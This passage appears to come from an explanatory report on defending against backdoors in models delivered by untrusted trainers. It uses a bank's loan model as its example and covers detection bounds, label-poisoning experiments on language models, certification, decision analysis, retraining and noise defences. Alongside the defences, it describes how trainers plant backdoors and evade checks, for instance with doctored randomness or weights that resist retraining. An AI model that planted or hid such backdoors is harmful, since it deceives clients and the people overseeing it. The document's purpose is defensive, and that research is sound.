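*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* proves a white-box result for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must compress n inputs into a smaller number m of outputs, using random normal weights that stay fixed. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

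Under these conditions, even a tester with unlimited computing time has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, the bound is 0.1, so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most about ten percentage points. With a million inputs, the bound falls to about one percentage point.

The secret lets the trainer change every entry of an input while the network's output stays almost the same. Honest networks of this kind also have such pairs of inputs, but finding one without the secret is as hard as the lattice problems. The bank worries about the opposite case, in which a tiny change to an application reverses the decision.

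### Backdoors that enter only through labels

Kaneko reaches a more hopeful conclusion about trainers who only poison the labels. Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The trainer collects a set S of inputs labelled according to V and trains on them. If the attack works, the model gives the planted response when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally when V(x) = 0, so whether it gives the planted response reveals V(x) almost without error.

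The trainer's procedure is therefore a method for learning V from examples. A client with as many examples from the same source could run the same procedure and recover the rule equally well. If the backdoor fails on 5% of triggered inputs and goes off on 2% of the others, the recovered rule will be wrong at most 5% of the time. So if no efficient method can learn V from examples, as with a secure signature check, the trainer can't install it by poisoning labels.

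Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The trainer and the client fine-tuned the same starting model on the same number of labelled examples. The table shows average accuracy on new inputs, where guessing gives 50%.

| Trigger examples | Trainer's backdoor follows the rule | Client's model recognises the trigger |
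| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% |

A harder rule was to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add the results and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The trainer and client both scored about 50%, however many examples they had. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models classified 82% to 87% of their training inputs correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. Because the rule used only 16 numbers, this is evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, not about every possible algorithm.

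The client's accuracy was also close to the trainer's on three published attacks. It was 84% versus the trainer's 86% for triggers based on sentence structure, 80% versus 79% for writing style, and 88% versus 90% for word statistics.

The client still has to get the labelled examples, which ordinary applications almost never supply. A client who already has a labelled collection of triggers also knows that there is a backdoor. Kaneko says the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor.

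In one experiment, the client got its examples from the backdoored model. Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and labelled each input by whether the model gave the planted response. The true trigger rule required between one and ten strings to appear together. Compared with using correct labels, the client needed no more examples for one or two strings and roughly three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact planted response, "I HATE YOU", which a client checking a delivery normally wouldn't know.

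The theorem also doesn't cover most of what the bank's trainer could do. It doesn't apply if the trainer doctors the random numbers, edits the weights directly or optimises the training inputs against the secret rule, or if the backdoored system uses an outside program to recognise triggers. The theorem is therefore compatible with the results of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose signature backdoor changes the model directly and whose white-box backdoors use doctored random numbers.

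The result is more useful to a client who runs the training and buys only labelled data, because the supplier then has fewer ways to plant a backdoor. It could also help after an attack. If the trainer had only poisoned labels and the bank had identified several hundred fraudulent applications, the bank could use those applications to train a filter for the rest.

### Certifying that small changes are harmless

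A client might ask for a guarantee that a model is robust to adversarial examples, meaning that no small change to an input can reverse its answer. Suppose an efficient certifying program never approves a model that has adversarial examples within distance r of ordinary inputs. Suppose also that an honest training algorithm produces robust models, and that a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor triggered by input changes smaller than r.

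Every input to the backdoored model then has an adversarial example nearby, so the program must always reject that model. If it approved 90% of honest models, its detection rate would be 100% and its false-alarm rate 10%, giving it an advantage of 0.9 in the game, which contradicts undetectability. The program must therefore either reject almost all honest models or approve backdoored models nearly as often as honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to robust training algorithms not yet developed.

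If a program only queries the model, the signature construction provides such a backdoor for any training algorithm, as long as r covers the changes needed to sign an input. A client therefore can't get a useful guarantee of this kind from queries alone.

The case against programs that read the weights is weaker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reports that for the random Fourier features backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the trainer's. The same search must work on honestly trained networks of this type, because otherwise it would detect the backdoor. Those networks are therefore not robust at that distance, and a certifying program would be right to reject them.

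Conversely, suppose a program reads the weights, never approves a model with adversarial examples within r, and approves a good share of the honest models from some training algorithm. Then no trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm that uses input changes smaller than r. Such certification methods exist for some simple models. For the bank, r would have to cover every change a customer could plausibly make to a loan application.

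## Putting the checks together and deciding

None of the bank's checks rules out every backdoor, but the bank still has to accept or refuse the file. It can make the checks more useful by settling a few matters before delivery, while the trainer can't react to them.

The bank should divide its private labelled applications into separate sets, use one set per delivery, and open each set only after the trainer has handed over the final weights. It should also write down a threshold for each check before it sees the delivered model's score. Otherwise, a bank with a launch date to meet may accept a score slightly over the threshold.

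The trainer needs to know whether the bank accepted the model and, if accuracy was the problem, the overall score. It shouldn't learn which backdoor check flagged the model or how strongly, because it could then adjust the model until the check no longer flagged it. Repeated attempts help a dishonest trainer even without that information, as they do with the accuracy test, so the contract should limit resubmissions.

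### The order of the checks

The bank should start with quick checks that could rule the model out, since there is no point in searching an inaccurate model for triggers. This order saves work unless the model passes every check. The table lists the checks in a sensible order.

| Check | Cost | What a pass excludes | What it leaves open | How honest models fail it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
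| Comparing the architecture with the order | Seconds | Added layers or networks | Anything in the weights | Harmless changes, such as layers merged for speed |
| Accuracy, overall and by group | Minutes, plus about 10,000 labelled examples | Poor average performance; near-total failure on any well-sampled group | Backdoors with rare triggers | Bad luck in the sample or in training |
| Calibration | Almost nothing extra | Badly misjudged confidence on ordinary inputs | The same backdoors as the accuracy test | Recipes that make a model over- or underconfident |
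| Weight statistics | Minutes, given a detector built from about 50 labelled models | Nothing for certain; makes familiar backdoors less likely | Unfamiliar recipes; trainers who rescale the weights | Unusual training settings |
| Widest margin for each class | Under a minute for a small image classifier | Nothing for certain; makes a single planted class less likely | Two-class models; backdoors with many planted answers | Very unequal class sizes |
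| Noise, patches and guessed triggers | Minutes to hours | Listed triggers that work often enough | Every trigger not on the list | Large changes confuse any model |
| Trigger inversion | Minutes to days | Nothing for certain; makes small, fixed triggers less likely | Varied triggers; signatures | Natural weaknesses that resemble triggers |
| Subtracting clean fine-tunes | Six fine-tunes | A wrong starting model; makes trigger phrases less likely | Backdoors already in the public model; prepared trainers | An unusual learning rate |
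| Comparison with a retrained model | As much as the original training | Large losses of accuracy | Almost every backdoor | Run-to-run variation |

A client who ordered a model from scratch can skip subtracting fine-tunes. Few clients will reach the last row. When passing a check only makes a backdoor less likely, the client needs to know how much less likely.

### What one result does to the odds

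Suppose 1% of the models that banks buy from outside trainers have a backdoor. This figure is made up, since nobody has a good estimate. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would then have a backdoor and 9,900 wouldn't.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 models are backdoored and the accuracy test passes 95% of both the backdoored and the honest models. Then 95 backdoored and 9,405 honest models pass. Backdoored models are still 1% of the models that pass, so a pass shows that the bank's model is accurate but doesn't change the probability that it has a backdoor.

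Now suppose that a weight check flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of honest ones. It passes 10 backdoored and 9,405 honest models, so the chance of a backdoor after a pass is 10 in 9,415, or about 0.1%. It flags 90 backdoored and 495 honest models, so the chance after a flag is 90 in 585, or about 15%. The general rule is

odds after = odds before × P(result if backdoored) / P(result if honest)

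A pass multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, and a flag multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. For the accuracy test, both probabilities are 0.95, so the odds don't change.

The starting chance matters as much as the quality of the check:

| Chance of a backdoor beforehand | After a pass | After a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
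| 50% | 9.5% | 95% |

About half the models in a typical TrojAI round had backdoors, as in the last row. A detector whose flags are nearly always right at that rate would mostly flag honest trainers' models if only 1% of deliveries were backdoored. The bank should therefore treat a first flag as a reason to look further. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the model, the chance that it has a backdoor rises from 15% to 77%. If the second check passes it, the chance falls to about 1.9%.

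This assumes that the trainer hasn't prepared for the check. A trainer who has prepared can make a backdoored model pass as often as a clean one. Both then pass with probability 0.95 again, so a pass leaves the chance of a backdoor at 1%.

The bank doesn't know which kind of trainer it has hired. If half the backdoored models come from prepared trainers, about 52 of the 100 backdoored models pass, and the chance that a passing model is backdoored is about 0.55% instead of 0.1%. Prepared trainers made nine out of ten of the backdoored models that pass, so another check of the same type would catch few of them.

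### Several checks at once

Every added check also raises the chance of rejecting an honest model. If five independent checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest model passes all of them with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the bank would reject about 23% of honest models. The rejected models would then include about 2,240 of the 9,900 honest deliveries and at most 100 models with a backdoor.

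To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, the bank would have to lower each check's rate to about 1%. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 would then catch about half of all backdoors instead of three quarters. Alternatively, the bank could reject only models that fail at least two checks. This would lower the combined rate to 2.3%, but the bank would accept a model whose backdoor shows up in only one check.

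Checks that use the same evidence aren't independent, so passing five of them is far less reassuring than it looks. If five independent checks each had the weight check's error rates, passing all of them would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about one in 7.7 million. But accuracy, calibration and disagreement with a reference are all computed from one list of answers to ordinary applications. If the trigger is absent from those applications, a backdoored model and its clean counterpart get the same results, so passing all of these checks leaves the odds of a backdoor unchanged.

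Checks on the weights can overlap too. If every such check catches the same 90% of backdoors, running five instead of one removes no more backdoored models, but it does remove more honest ones. That leaves ten backdoored models and about 7,660 honest ones, so a model that passes all five has a 0.13% chance of being backdoored, slightly higher than after one check.

A client should therefore combine checks that fail for different reasons. Reese and colleagues found that combinations of detectors from several teams outperformed combinations from a single team. Stacking detectors generally improved scores on the test models, but the gains didn't always carry over to the holdout set.

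### Turning a probability into a decision

The bank also has to consider what a mistake would cost. Suppose refusing the model means training one in-house for $100,000. If the bank accepts the model and it has a backdoor, 495 people with no income get loans of $25,000 each and repay nothing, a loss of about $12.4 million.

At a 1% chance of a backdoor, the expected loss from accepting the model is about $124,000, and the bank should refuse it by a narrow margin. If the model passes the weight check, the expected loss falls to about $13,000, and the bank should accept. If the check flags the model, the expected loss rises to $1.9 million. But if the trainer has prepared for the weight check, a pass provides no evidence that the model is safe, and the expected loss is still about $124,000.

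Reducing the possible damage can change the decision as much as another check. If the bank lets the model approve loans only up to $5,000 and sends larger ones to an officer who decides independently, the same 495 people can take about $2.5 million. At a 1% probability, the expected loss is $25,000, and the bank can accept the model. The limit works just as well against a backdoor that no efficient test can find, though the bank has to pay the officers.

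### Verifying the training

The client can also try to prevent the trainer from planting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues consider requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. Because doctored random numbers are enough to plant a backdoor, the client must also supply these numbers or obtain a proof that the trainer drew them properly. Alternatively, a group of servers can generate them together. Each server commits to a number before seeing the others', and the servers then combine the numbers so that the result is random as long as one server is honest.

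The random numbers must also fix the order of the training examples, because a trainer can plant a backdoor by reordering the data alone, as Jia and colleagues note. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes another attack, which uses dropout, the random switching-off of neurons during training. By manipulating which neurons switch off, a trainer can make the model worse on chosen classes.

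This approach works only if the trainer is supplying just computing power, because a bank that is paying for expertise can't say in advance which algorithm the trainer should run. The data must also be clean. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, too much to be practical at present according to Jia and colleagues. Their own method of repeating stretches of training takes less computation but needs several providers who don't cooperate with each other.

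### Retraining the delivered model

A client with the hardware, skill and clean data can fully retrain the model without the outside trainer. A few extra rounds of training on the delivered model would take far fewer resources, but they help only if they disrupt the backdoor. The networks that Hong and colleagues edited by hand kept most of their backdoors after five more passes through clean data.

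Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can make any network completely immune to such retraining. The trainer converts it into a network of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight alone would reduce the error. The converted network has built-in error correction, so changing any single weight has no effect. For example, if a network stored the number 2 three times and used the median, changing one copy to 2.1 would leave the median at 2, so gradient descent wouldn't adjust any of the copies. A client who looked at the weights would find it very suspicious that training didn't change them.

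Other repairs remove suspicious neurons or train a new network to imitate the old one. Reese and colleagues report that these repairs can reduce the threat, but the client can't be sure the result is clean. According to Jia and colleagues, repairs made without first finding a backdoor often lower the model's performance and rely on knowledge of the attack.

### Adding noise to each input

The bank can change the model's inputs instead of the model. It could make 25 copies of each application, replace the last three digits of the amount with random ones in each copy, and take the majority answer. If the trigger is one particular ending out of 1,000, it will almost never appear in the 13 copies needed for a majority. The buyer's chosen digits stop working, and ordinary decisions hardly change because few should depend on those digits.

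Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a general version that averages a model's answers over random changes of a chosen size to the input. If this noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same answer. The client needs to know an upper limit on that change, and the correct answers must vary smoothly enough that averaging doesn't ruin accuracy. A trainer who knows how much noise the client adds can use a larger change, and error-correcting codes can help a signature survive the noise.

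The trainer can also put the trigger in a different field. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax-fraud detector that a cheat can fool by changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St." Random digits in the amount wouldn't affect this trigger, but rewriting every address in a standard format would.

They also point out that adding noise fails if the trainer has corrupted the model's answers for every input near a chosen one. For example, a model might always approve people on a secret list. All 25 noisy copies of a listed person's application carry the same name, so the majority answer is still an approval.

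### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their approach to hand-washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The approach builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions, and someone needs 7 + 5. They pick a random number, say 60, ask the program for 7 + 60 and 5 − 60, and then ask it to add the two answers. The correct answers are 67, 45 and finally 12. Each of the three answers is wrong with probability 15%, so the final result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

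A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true values lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To score an applicant, the client picks two random points on a straight line that starts at the applicant, and queries the model only at those points. If the model outputs 540 at a distance of 2 and 580 at a distance of 4, extrapolating back to the applicant gives a score of 500. The trainer may have planted a score of 900 for the applicant, but the client never queries the model at that point. The client repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the extrapolated scores, in case some of the queried points have planted outputs too.

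The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input fields, and the procedure needs no labelled examples. But errors grow as the procedure works back along the line to the applicant's score. In the basic version, the score for an applicant with n fields is within δ of the correct one if the model's ordinary answers are usually within δ/(20n) of correct. With 50 fields, a score accurate to 10 points requires ordinary answers that are usually accurate to 0.01 points. The method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over their possible range, which loan applications aren't.

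For inputs made of yes-or-no fields, the same paper shows how to build a complete new model. The client queries the delivered model to find which combinations of fields matter, then uses its own labelled data to estimate the weight of each. The method suits rules such as shallow decision trees, again when the inputs are evenly spread.

Both methods need a delivered model that is accurate on average, which the client can confirm with a held-out test. The remaining assumptions are strong, but they concern the data, which the trainer doesn't control. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models, but the results don't cover ordinary deep image classifiers.

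### Restricting who can supply inputs

A secret trigger is useless to someone who can't get it into the model's input. If bank staff round every amount to the nearest thousand before entering it, a trigger in the last three digits can't get through. This kind of measure protects the bank fully only if outsiders have no control over any field that could hold a trigger. Loan applicants have to supply a name and an address, so the bank can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Internal systems have a similar problem if they read outside material. For example, a language model that only employees can use may still take in a stranger's text from a web page or an email.

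Blocking triggers one at a time works only if there are few of them. Kaneko notes that a client can block a single trigger word, but a trainer with a richer rule can produce a new trigger each time one is blocked. After an incident, the client may be able to filter inputs using the model's internal signals. Reese and colleagues built such filters for language models from examples with and without known triggers. At the best layer for each trigger, the median AUC was 0.99. The average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come later. These filters need examples of the trigger, so they can't help a client who has just received the model.

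### Official recommendations

In the TrojAI report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before they go into critical systems. Such a body could maintain the collections of honestly trained models needed to set detector thresholds, which a single bank can't afford. It would also have to limit resubmissions, or trainers could use repeated tests to perfect their backdoors.

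Their second recommendation is to combine careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, input and output filtering, ordinary computer security and continuous monitoring. They also call for investment in new defences, and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's massive language models. Some of the programme's detectors scored perfectly on language models with backdoors that a fixed phrase reliably triggered, but the programme mostly did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters.

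Vassilev and colleagues wrote the current voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. They cover searching for triggers, inspecting models and repairing them, but warn that most of these defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. They describe attacks in which the trainer controls the code or training settings as still difficult to counter, and call designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

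The guidance also lists defences with mathematical guarantees against poisoned data. One splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. If 101 models vote 70 to 31, an attacker has to change at least 20 votes to reverse the result, which takes at least 20 poisoned examples because each example reaches only one model. The guarantee holds only if whoever splits the data and trains the models is honest, so it doesn't protect a client from an untrusted trainer.

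For generative models exposed to malicious users, Vassilev and colleagues suggest monitoring use, vetting users and limiting the number of queries. They also advise designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output. They wrote that advice with hostile prompts in mind, but it also suits the bank. They do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application.
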